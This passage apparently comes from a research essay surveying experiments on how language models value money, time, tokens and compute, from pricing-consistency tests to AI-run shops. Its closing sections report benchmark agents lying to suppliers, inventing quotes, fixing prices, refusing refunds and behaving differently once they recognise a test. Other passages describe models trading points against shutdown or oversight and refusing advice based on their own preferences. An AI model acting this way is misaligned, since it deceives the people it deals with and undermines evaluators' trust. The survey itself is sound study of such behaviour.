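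A model could pass a consistency check in every role and still not value resources fungibly. Andrews recommends checking consistency within one role at a time, for example as a grocery shopper and then as a retirement investor. But a model could be consistent as a programmer and consistent as a shopkeeper while valuing a GPU-hour at $4 in one role and $1 in the other. To detect this, a researcher would have to test its purchases from both roles together.

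### Two ways to ask for a price

Ford and colleagues asked models for prices directly. Each prompt described a user, such as a traveller who mainly wants a low fare. In some prompts, they asked for the highest price the user would pay for one item. In others, they described two offers and asked how much the second offer's price would have to change for the user to like both equally. If a model's answers reflect a single set of dollar values, its answers to the two kinds of question must agree.

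Suppose a slow flight costs $220 and a fast one costs $360, and the model estimates that the user would pay at most $300 for the slow flight and $400 for the fast one. The slow flight would then leave the user $80 better off and the fast one only $40 better off, so the fast flight would have to be $40 cheaper to match the slow one. If the model compares the offers directly and estimates that the fast flight must be $100 cheaper, the two estimates differ by $60. If it estimates instead that the fast flight could cost $20 more and still match the slow one, the two estimates would lead to different choices.

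Another check uses only comparisons and adds a third flight, M. If M could cost $10 more and still match A, and B would have to be $50 cheaper to match M, then B should have to be $40 cheaper to match A. A direct answer of $100 would again be off by $60. This is like checking whether converting dollars to euros and then to yen gives the same result as converting dollars directly to yen.

The researchers asked six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, repeating each question 15 times in fresh sessions. Every model gave inconsistent answers. Depending on the model, the gap between direct answers and differences in maximum prices was too large to be plausibly due to chance in 42% to 88% of cases. For the check with a third offer, the range was 6% to 69%. In 2% to 13% of cases, direct comparison clearly favoured one offer but the maximum prices clearly favoured the other.

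Ford and colleagues also gave each item the dollar value that best fit a model's answers, then measured the typical remaining error. The percentages are that error as a share of the average listed price.

| Model | Flights | Apartments, per month | Hotels, per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (5%) | $38 (2%) | $109 (20%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2%) | $48 (2%) | $104 (19%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4%) | $52 (2%) | $106 (19%) |
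| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3%) | $74 (3%) | $128 (23%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (5%) | $142 (6%) | $198 (36%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5%) | $65 (3%) | $247 (45%) |

The hotel errors probably result partly from the design. The rooms had half a star, 2.8 stars or 5 stars and cost $100, $550 or $1,000 a night, so the models had to consider paying $1,000 for a half-star room. The fit also had only three hotel values to explain 23 answers, compared with 19 flight values for 38 answers, so it could match more of the inconsistent answers about flights.

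Small average errors can still change a decision. Claude Opus 4.8's typical error on flights was 5%, but its two kinds of answer clearly favoured different flights in 5 of 18 comparisons. Qwen had some of the largest errors but failed the fewest checks. Its answers probably varied more between attempts, which makes a real discrepancy harder to distinguish from chance.

Errors also grew when the researchers split one change, such as a shorter flight, into many small steps and added up the model's price for each. GPT-OSS's total differed from its price for the whole change by 8% of the average price with two steps and by 36% with sixteen. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap grew from 6% to 17%. The researchers tried only four such sequences, but the results suggest that an agent could price a large change quite differently all at once than in small steps.

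The models were estimating what a described user would pay, with no money at stake themselves. A model could have stable prices for its own purchases and still guess inconsistently about someone else's. The checks also assume that a dollar is worth the same to the user no matter how much they spend. A renter paying $3,400 a month has less left over than one paying $1,400 and may value each remaining dollar more, so even a consistent person could fail the checks. People's stated prices also depend on the question, and Ford and colleagues did not run the same checks on people.

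Researchers can also work out prices from a model's choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose a Hong Kong hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs that differed in price, view, floor and other features. If a harbour view adds 0.6 to the utility fitted to a model's choices and an extra HK$100 subtracts 0.2, the implied price of the view is HK$300. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave usable prices, generally higher than those of human guests in an earlier study. Several smaller models did not. They tended to choose the first room regardless of its features, and their fitted utilities implied that they preferred to pay more.

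The larger models' prices rose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, and fell when it described a student on a tight budget. A good assistant should adjust its prices this way, since the two users want different things. But paraphrasing the question also shifted the prices, even though rewording gives the user no reason to value the view differently.

### The price of risk

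*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures the rate at which twelve models trade investment returns against risk. The models received each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. They had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

All twelve models favoured portfolios that offered higher returns with less risk. They also passed wherever the researchers could test for continuity. When a portfolio that a model liked less than a reference portfolio was gradually changed into one it liked more, the model's preference switched at some point along the way. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the one exception to the high transitivity scores mentioned earlier, scoring 0.857 out of 1.

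The researchers summarised each model's choices with the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A higher β means that the model demands more return for taking a given risk. Every model had a positive β, but the values ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose each model holds a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%. On these figures, Qwen would accept a standard deviation of 35% if the return rose to about 11.1%, whereas Ministral would want about 15.2%. A user who asks an AI agent to invest some money without specifying how much risk to take could therefore get very different portfolios from different models.

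The models were much less consistent when the researchers changed how they presented the options. Given two identical portfolios labelled A and B, nine of the twelve models chose the same letter at least 95% of the time on average. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it could matter when products are merely similar. For most of the other scores, including those for transitivity, the researchers showed every menu in both orders and averaged out the effect of position. An agent that sees a list of products only once doesn't have this correction, so its choices between similar products may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

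The models' odds of choosing one portfolio over another also changed when the researchers added a third that was worse than both. If the odds change by a factor of r, where r is at least 1, the test score is 2/(1 + r), so unchanged odds score 1 and a threefold change scores 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to about a fifteenfold change.

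The effect of a change of that size depends on how strong the preference was to begin with. If a model was choosing one portfolio 99.9% of the time, it would still choose it 98.5% of the time after a fifteenfold fall in the odds. If it was choosing the portfolio 80% of the time, the share would fall to 21%. The models' rankings were therefore fairly stable, though the strength of their preferences varied. An irrelevant option is most likely to alter a purchase when the real alternatives are almost equally good, which is also when the agent loses least by switching.

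Training can give a model a chosen price of risk. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral, and another towards 0.0045. On menus new to both copies, the measured βs were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both copies also treated identical portfolios almost equally, but adding a worse option affected the more cautious copy more than it affected the original model.

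The experiment shows that training can produce a precise exchange rate within one kind of task. The test menus were all portfolio choices like those in training, so it doesn't show whether the cautious copy would also be cautious when stocking a shop. Andrews suggests broader training that would penalise a model for inconsistent purchases across many sorts of budget, without specifying which preferences it should have. But if each penalty covers only one role, a model could avoid them all by using a different, internally consistent set of prices in each role.

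### Labels and learned values

In the best-known test of mental accounting, people decide whether to pay for a theatre seat after a loss. In one version, they arrive at the theatre and find that they have lost their ticket. In the other, they haven't bought a ticket yet but have lost the same amount in cash. The loss is equal in both versions, so someone who treats money as fungible should give the same answer, but people are often less willing to pay after losing the ticket, as if the play now cost twice as much.

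In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) used management decisions to test 20 models for 30 biases, including mental accounting. For most of the tests, the score is the difference between a model's ratings in two versions of a question, divided by the larger rating. A model whose willingness to pay fell by about three quarters when a loss was labeled differently would score about 0.75. GPT-4o scored 0.74 on mental accounting, its second-highest score across the 30 biases.

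GPT-4o's training data probably included many discussions of the theatre problem, so the model may have been repeating the usual human answer. Its score is evidence that labels can affect what a model recommends in familiar stories, but weaker evidence about how an agent would spend from two accounts with different names. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the result may not hold for its successors.

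*Representation Without Control* (2026) applies a related test to language models. People tend to take more risk while a loss exists only on paper, and less once they have settled it by moving money out of the account. The distinction matters in mental accounting because settling a loss closes the account, but it shouldn't affect an agent that cares only about its total wealth, since the loss is the same size either way.

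A model's valuations can also depend on which options it compared while learning them. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tests this with bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and sees the reward. The agent learns about the options in pairs and later chooses between new combinations of them. As in the experiments on people described earlier, an agent that remembers only how each option compared with its partner could make mistakes. It might choose a supplier that saves it $20 over one that saves it $30, because the first was the better of its pair and the second was the worse.

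*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models show this kind of bias. A language model can learn it within a single conversation, without any change to its weights, so consistent training wouldn't necessarily prevent it. An agent could start two jobs valuing compute the same and finish them valuing it differently because it met different alternatives in each.

### Tokens, time and money

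When an AI agent thinks for longer, it uses more tokens, which cost money, and keeps its user waiting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) adds these costs together:

total cost = charge for using the model + value of the user's waiting time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, at its highest effort setting, cost $1.24 in charges per problem on programming problems it reliably solved. Counting the user's time at the average wage raised the cost to $4.62, so waiting made up 73% of the total. This assumes the user can do nothing else while the model writes its answer. A user who does other work in the meantime loses much less, so the agent should put a lower price on waiting time for that user.

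An agent with stable exchange rates between money, time and tokens must keep those rates consistent with each other. Suppose it will pay up to $1 to save its user two minutes, and values 100,000 tokens at $1. It should then be willing to use up to 100,000 tokens to save two minutes. If it will use only 20,000, its rate between tokens and time depends on whether the comparison goes through money, and it may pay $1 to save two minutes that it could have saved with tokens it values at less than $1.

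Existing studies often measure only one of these rates at a time. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) cites one study in which models and people agreed strongly on the value of travel time, and another in which models varied considerably in how they traded waiting time for money. These results measure the value models place on people's time, which may not match how they would ration their own tokens.

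How steeply models discount future money also seems to depend on the model and the question. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) offered nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to fifty years and a smaller sum immediately. Three of them answered coherently enough to analyse, and all three discounted future money more steeply than people do. But Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide money between today and a month later, and estimated that it was slightly more patient than people.

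Ross and colleagues also compared how GPT-4 treated possible losses when it played a person and when it advised one. It was less averse to losses when it played a teenager than by default, but when it gave advice, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to teenagers or the middle-aged. GPT-4 is an old model, but the comparison shows why a price measured in one role may not apply in another. An agent might price the same risk differently when it advises a customer in a chat than when it runs the customer's shop.

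## Do measured preferences carry over into what models do?

A language model's ranking of outcomes may not affect what it does when given a task, so several groups have tested whether the ranking predicts anything besides the model's answers to similar questions.

### Working for a preferred outcome

The most direct test is in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman. They fitted utilities to the choices that seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, made between outcomes. Some outcomes were government policies, and others were numbers of lives saved among people of a certain religion or nationality or animals of a certain species.

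The models then entered imaginary competitions to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. Each model wrote every piece twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome each was written for.

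The judges compared 8,400 pairs and saw a difference in 3,865 of them. The piece written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

This result alone could mean that the models always write as well as they can, or that the judges can't tell good writing from better writing. Zhou and Ackerman checked both possibilities by changing other parts of the prompt. They also tracked 59 features of the text, such as length and depth of argument, and counted how many moved in the direction the judges favoured.

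| Change to the prompt | Win rate | Features that moved the favoured way |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal for maximum effort | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 66.1% |
| Preferred prize instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| Harmful prize instead of none | 40.5% | 40.7% |

The appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were able to write better and the judges could detect the difference. Harmful prizes, such as funding for bioweapons research, made the writing worse, so the sentence about the prize also affected the models' output.

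These controls matter because of how an agent with real goals should decide how hard to try. If extra effort raises its chance of winning by Δp, the effort is worth

Δp × [U(prize) − U(no prize)],

and it should try harder for a prize it values more. The exception is an agent that finds effort costless, which should do its best for any prize it wants at all. But these models weren't doing their best, since a few sentences of encouragement improved their work. They might have doubted that extra effort would affect the result, though nothing in the prompts suggested this.

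A larger utility gap between the two prizes didn't reliably help either. In the 10% of pairs with the largest gap, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online post about the experiment, attributes this to policies the models ranked low, for which they seem to have written worse essays than usual. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

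One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same prompts and did have an effect, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The first point is only partly convincing, because a model trained to avoid helping with bioweapons might hold back even in a scenario it thinks is fictional.

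The appeal for effort was also an instruction not to produce "a default or merely adequate essay", whereas a prize only gives a model a reason to try harder. The models' response to the appeal shows that they had room to improve. But training teaches models to do what users ask, so the response isn't an example of a model working harder for something it wants.

The prizes were lives and policies, and no model could win money, compute or time for itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would work harder for resources. But it does weaken any direct inference from a model's answers about money to what it will do to get money.

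### Advice, refusals and test scores

Preferences seem to carry over into some other kinds of behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five unnamed leading models. They asked each model to compare 72 entities that could receive donations and then, in separate conversations, asked which of two entities a user should donate to. The two rankings were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 (1 would mean an identical order). When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

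This is weaker evidence about how models act than it looks. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question, and a model could answer both from the same associations. Dividing the $100,000 is closer to managing a budget, but the correlation compares only the order of the amounts and ignores their sizes.

Refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused to give donation advice more often when they liked the entities less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Users would have had trouble noticing this pattern from the reasons the models gave. On a later reading test, one model's objection that answering would be cheating was more common when the money would go to an entity it liked less.

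That test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt said that correct answers would let the user win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest relationship between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred.

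Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, such as searching the web or solving security puzzles. These tests covered only ten entities and 69 tasks, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

One explanation is that training to be helpful overrides the models' preferences whenever a user needs something done. Another is that the preferences are only learned associations, which produce consistent rankings but have little effect on how the models do tasks. The first would be more worrying, because a suppressed preference could reappear when the model isn't helping anyone. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show what the models would do after thinking about their goals, because it kept their reasoning to a minimum.

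### Choosing a task and then doing it

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, each model had to work on the task it picked. In one experiment, a model chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and putting words in alphabetical order), and the other three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms).

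Models generally chose the short version more often for tedious work than for creative work of the same length, which a preference for saving tokens would not explain on its own. This gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the gap's correlation with a general measure of capability was 0.83. Among the nine that don't reason, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

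The researchers call this tedium aversion and think developers probably didn't intend it, since users often want AI to do exactly this sort of work. But a model might also choose the shorter list because it expects to make errors on the longer one, in order to do the job properly. Sorting 160 words offers more chances for a mistake than sorting 80, whereas an eightieth metaphor can't be wrong in the same way.

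The experiments also measured agreement between models. Pairs of models had a median correlation of 0.79 in their preferences among types of question, such as relationship advice or explaining a concept, and 0.53 in their preferences among professional tasks from different industries. Models also differed more in how they spent free time when they had tools. They mostly produced contemplative essays when asked to write whatever they liked, but with a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. So a preference measured in conversation may be a poor guide to what a particular model does with tools.

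None of the four main categories of free-time activity involved acquiring money or compute. This is weak evidence about whether models value them, because each session lasted at most ten turns and offered few ways to get either.

The finding that more capable models have fewer circular preferences is also less certain for professional tasks. Some models strongly favoured whichever task came first. Llama 3.3 70B's odds of choosing the first task were about 257 times its odds of choosing the second. When the researchers left out the models with the strongest bias towards the first task, the trend for professional tasks was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the trend for questions remained. They prefer to include those models because circular preferences are incoherent whatever causes them.

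In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models first rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, one at a time. In separate sessions, they chose between two tasks and did the one they chose. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the one it rejected. When it switched between the two, its ratings of them didn't differ significantly.

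Together with the competition results, this suggests that preferences about tasks predict which task a model picks, but preferences about outcomes don't predict how well it performs. In his comments on the study, Ackerman suggests one reason for the difference: a model's stated preference for a task may partly be a prediction that it would do the task well.

### Is a token worth more in dull work?

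Suppose tedium aversion is real, and a thousand tokens of sorting bother a model more than a thousand tokens of metaphors. Whether the model then values tokens differently in different settings, which would violate fungibility, depends on what it cares about.

A worker might charge $30 an hour for interesting work and $40 for dull work. An hour is worth the same to her in either job, because she gives up the same evening at home for it. The extra $10 compensates her for the boredom. She would violate fungibility only if she valued a free hour differently depending on which job she had set it aside for.

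The same reasoning applies to an agent that divides a fixed stock of tokens between a dull job D and a creative job C. Let f(x) be the value of the work it produces with x tokens, and let k be how much it dislikes each token of that kind of work. Its best division satisfies

f_D′(x_D) − k_D = f_C′(x_C) − k_C = λ.

Suppose that k is 2 per thousand tokens for sorting and 0 for metaphors. The agent should stop sorting when another thousand tokens would add 5 points of value in sorting and 3 in metaphors. Its operator, who cares only about the work, would like more sorting, because moving a thousand tokens there from metaphors would gain 2 points. But λ is 3 in both jobs, so the agent's valuation of tokens is fungible.

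A clearer test would give the agent two allowances, "sorting tokens" and "metaphor tokens", and let it spend either kind on sorting or on writing metaphors. If it gave up two sorting tokens for one metaphor token, its dislike of sorting couldn't explain the trade, because the agent could have used the sorting tokens to write metaphors. It would be making the same mistake people make with labelled money.

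Wang and colleagues' experiment had no shared stock, so a model that chose the shorter list couldn't use the tokens it saved for anything else. This means λ was zero and the choice could at most reveal k. Tedium aversion is therefore evidence that models treat different kinds of work as different goods, but it is very little evidence about whether they value tokens fungibly.

### Values inferred from decisions

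Researchers can also infer which values would explain a model's decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical cases. For each patient, a model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability p that the patient had the disease.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. If p is the probability of disease, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The expected penalty is lowest if the model rules the disease out when p is below 12.5%, diagnoses it when p is above 50%, and defers in between. The researchers worked backwards from each model's decisions and probabilities to estimate the relative penalties that best explained its behaviour,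 allowing for some randomness.

The researchers also asked the models to state the costs directly. The table shows how often each set of costs predicted the model's decisions. For the last column, they added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to decisions | Fitted, with probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
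| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own priorities badly, generally exaggerating how much more they cared about missing a disease than about raising a false alarm. The comparison is biased towards the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. Some of the consistency may also mean little, because in some cases a model almost always deferred. A very low cost of deferring explains that perfectly, just as someone who buys only meat passes the budget test.

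The effect of adding the probability to the prompt matters more for exchange rates. The number came from the model itself, so it added no new information about the patient. Yet the models deferred less when the prompt included it, as if deferring had become worse relative to making a mistake. If deferring means passing the case to a doctor, the value the models placed on a doctor's time depended on whether the prompt mentioned a number they had already worked out. Their decisions were fairly consistent within each version of the prompt, but the two versions implied different exchange rates between a doctor's time and mistakes.

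Yamin and colleagues also told the models how heavily to weigh each kind of error. The models' implied weightings usually moved towards the instructions, but some fell short, some overshot and a minority moved in the opposite direction. An operator who tells an agent how much a dollar or an hour is worth may have the same trouble.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used those preferences to predict the last round of several games, where there was no future to plan for. It compared predicted and actual results for the model's own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. The predictions missed most consistently on the model's own earnings, so answers to questions were a particularly unreliable guide to choices about money, even in a simple game.

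### When both choices are hypothetical

Other evidence of a gap between words and choices is harder to interpret. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles and then about particular situations. GPT-4.1 said that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In control of an imaginary car, it swerved into one person to save five pedestrians but wouldn't swerve into two. Across 23 principles, the probability that a model followed a principle differed between the general question and the situations by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, although it did choose in particular situations.

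Some of these differences aren't contradictions. A person could accept one death to prevent five and still think two is too many. In another example, the general question was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, and the particular question was which of two people the model liked. The model's opinion about people in general can differ from its own preference without inconsistency.

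Wang and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that both sets of answers are stated preferences, one about a principle and the other about a story. Gu and colleagues call the second set revealed preferences, but the car scenario was hypothetical and the model had no reason to think it was real. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that forcing a model to choose between two options mixes up its real preferences with the effects of the question format. Gu and colleagues' experiment does show that a model can apply different principles to different descriptions of a problem, which is what we would expect on the rival view if each description activates different learned responses.

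### Giving up points to avoid a penalty

A few experiments have tested whether models will give up one thing for another in a game. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine models to maximise their points by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In some versions, the prompt said that choosing 3 would also cause the model momentary pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10. Choosing 2 avoided the pain but earned one point fewer. Without any penalty, all nine models chose 3 every time, so they understood the game.

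Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the stated pain was mild and switched to 2 once it passed a threshold, as an agent with an exchange rate between points and pain would. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. They may give avoiding pain absolute priority, or they may treat even the mildest pain as worse than losing one point. When the game offered pleasure for choosing 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave up a point to get it.

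Models that gave up the point at one level of pain didn't always do so at higher levels. When the prompt described the pain in words, Command R+ gave up the point to avoid "intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". The experiment also tested only one-point sacrifices, so it can't show whether a model would give up ten points to avoid ten times as much pain.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced pain with consequences that might matter more to an AI system. In five versions, choosing 3 led to less GPU capacity, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned free time. The researchers tested eight models at 11 levels of intensity, 50 times at each. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 23 showed a statistically significant relationship between intensity and choice. Only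 five met the researchers' standard for a coherent preference, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

This is one of the few experiments in which a model could give something up to keep compute, but it is hard to infer from the results how much the models valued compute. The prompt gave the models the goal of maximising points, so a model that always chose 3 may have been following instructions. The models also had no evidence that anyone would take away their GPUs, and the points were worth nothing outside the game.

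Mikaelson and colleagues also varied whether the model was playing the final round or had more rounds to come. An agent that values compute as a means should give up more points to protect it when rounds remain, since it can't use the compute after the game ends. The results didn't fit that pattern, so the models that avoided the penalties don't seem to have done so based on what they could still do with the resources they kept.

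## Do working AI agents pursue money and compute in some settings and not others?

Companies have started letting AI agents run shops and manage a balance for weeks or months. These trials are less controlled than experiments that ask a model to choose between two options, but they show what models do with money while they work. Claude models have run several of these shops. Some models gave stock away, while others lied to suppliers to get a lower price.

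### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. Claudius was instructed to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

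In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop run by the AI agent Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into discounts, and it gave some items away. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

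Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. This fits the rival view, because a customer who asks for a discount by chat resembles a user who asks for help, and might trigger a habit that training rewarded in ordinary chats. But the habit doesn't explain why Claudius didn't sell the soft drink, since the sale would have pleased the customer and earned about $85. Claudius also had trouble remembering and learning from past decisions, and an agent that doesn't know what a cube cost may not realise that it is losing money.

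Loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the shop's second phase, according to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic had switched to newer models, revised the instructions and added a tool that always showed what Claudius had paid for its stock. It also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can tell how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic counts the checking procedure among the most effective changes, which suggests that some of the early losses came from missing information rather than indifference to profit.

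Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item. Cash may have treated a dollar lost through a refund differently from a dollar lost through a discount just because of the label. It may also have been following a rule, since it had banned prices with a margin below 50%, and a refund doesn't change the price. Some customers may have been owed their money back.

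Even the improved agents were easy to exploit. Wall Street Journal reporters took over a Claude-run machine in their newsroom and manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The agent had started with $1,000 and bought, among other things, a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

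### The same job with a score

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the job, called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model gets $500 and a vending machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs tells the model it will be judged only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

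The table gives average balances from September 2026. The descriptions of conduct also draw on the Arena, a version of the test in which models run competing machines at the same location.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes and took part in price-fixing |
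| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 calculated some of its lies from real figures. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these aren't memory errors.

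Claude Opus 5 treated customers very differently from Claudius. It paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655 in refunds.

The balances are weaker evidence about compute, because agents with similar balances can cost their operator very different amounts to run. Andon Labs paid about $810 in fees for each simulated year with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earned 93% as much.

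### Skill, instructions or values?

A model might earn more in the simulation than in the office because it is better at that job, has different instructions, or values money more there.

Skill accounts for much of the variation in scores. Grok 4.3 averaged $35 on the same test where Grok 4.7 later averaged $10,537. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and in one case paid $2.40 for cans of soda. An agent can want a larger balance and still make bad deals. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the simulation as a test of models' ability to acquire capital, which is different from an inclination to acquire it.

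Running a real business takes more of that ability. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent $100,000, a credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. By September, the shop was losing money quickly. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in real money. One of these businesses, which prints funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503 by early December 2026. Young businesses often lose money, so these results don't suggest that the agents were indifferent to money.

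Anthropic had also told Claudius to make a profit, so instructions can't fully explain its generosity. But Vending-Bench 2 measures success only by the bank balance, and a model that has learned to follow instructions should respond to that. Money is also the goal in this benchmark rather than a means, since it has no use after the year ends. A high score therefore isn't evidence for the thesis that agents want resources because resources serve most goals. In the writing competition described earlier, models worked harder when told to but not when offered a prize they preferred, which is another reason to distinguish obedience from wanting money.

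Values must also play some part, because models behaved very differently under the same instructions. It is tempting to conclude that the models that lied valued money more. Suppose an agent values each dollar at m and treats telling a lie as a cost of h. It will tell a lie that saves g dollars whenever

mg > h.

Doubling the agent's weight on money, m, has the same effect as halving its weight on honesty, h, so an agent that lies may care a lot about money or very little about honesty. GPT-6 Astra's score shows that an agent can make more money than its rivals without lying.

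The cost h also seems to depend on the kind of misconduct. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing and rejected it about thirty times, but it lied to suppliers. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that such limits depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how much harm it would do.

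The models may also doubt that the money is real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were part of a simulation. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps, placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. An agent can value real dollars consistently and still treat simulated dollars differently because it sees no reason to value them the same way.

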